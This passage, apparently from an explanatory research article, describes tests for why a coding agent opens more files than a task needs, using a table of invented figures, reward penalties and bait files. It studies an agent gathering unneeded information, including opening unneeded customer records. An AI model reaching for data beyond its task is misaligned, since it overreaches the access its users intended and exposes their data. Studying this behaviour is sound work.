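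Another test is to train an agent to stop gathering unnecessary information in one setting and measure whether it gathers less in another. *CaRT* (2025) trains models to decide after each step whether to continue or give a final answer, in settings that include medical diagnosis. If a model trained to stop asking patients unnecessary questions also opened fewer unnecessary files, the two behaviours would seem to have a common source, whereas no change in its file reading would make separate habits more likely.

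### Combining the tests

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests one coding agent on 200 tasks. Each condition keeps the changes from the one above it and adds another:

| Condition | Files read per task | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 12 | 74% |
| Needed files supplied at the start | 9 | 80% |
| Agent told that these files are sufficient | 7 | 80% |
| Test results shown after each edit | 5 | 80% |
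| Each read lowers the reward by 2% | 4 | 80% |

Supplying the needed files removes three reads, while supplying unrelated files raises the total to 13. Poor search skill accounts for at most those three reads, because even an expert has to read something to find the code. Uncertainty about whether the files were sufficient accounts for two more, checking for another two, and the lack of a penalty for reading for one. These eight reads might be divided differently if the changes were made in a different order.

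The agent still makes four reads, although beforehand it estimates a 78% chance of success if it submits now and 79% if it reads four more files. Each read reduces the reward by 2%, so the expected reward from reading is 0.79 × 0.98⁴ = 0.73, and by its own estimates the agent should submit. This is evidence against reasonable uncertainty as the explanation for the extra reads, provided that the stated estimates guide the agent's behaviour. Poor budgeting is also an unlikely explanation, because the agent formats files much less often when formatting carries the same penalty.

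The remaining explanations are a habit and a general tendency to gather more than the task needs. On separate tasks that need nothing from the repository, the agent again reads four files, usually the README and configuration files. A checkpoint from the start of training reads one, as does a copy trained throughout with a penalty on reads.

The agent opens the interesting file, `outage_2019.md`, in 22 of 500 runs and the dull file in 20 of another 500. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 3, so a strong preference for the interesting file is unlikely. When booking hotels with unfamiliar tools, the early and late checkpoints each open about 0.2 unneeded customer records per task.

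The habit explains all of these results, while the general tendency explains few. None of these runs had a later task, so the tendency could still exist in a form that appears only when information might help with one.
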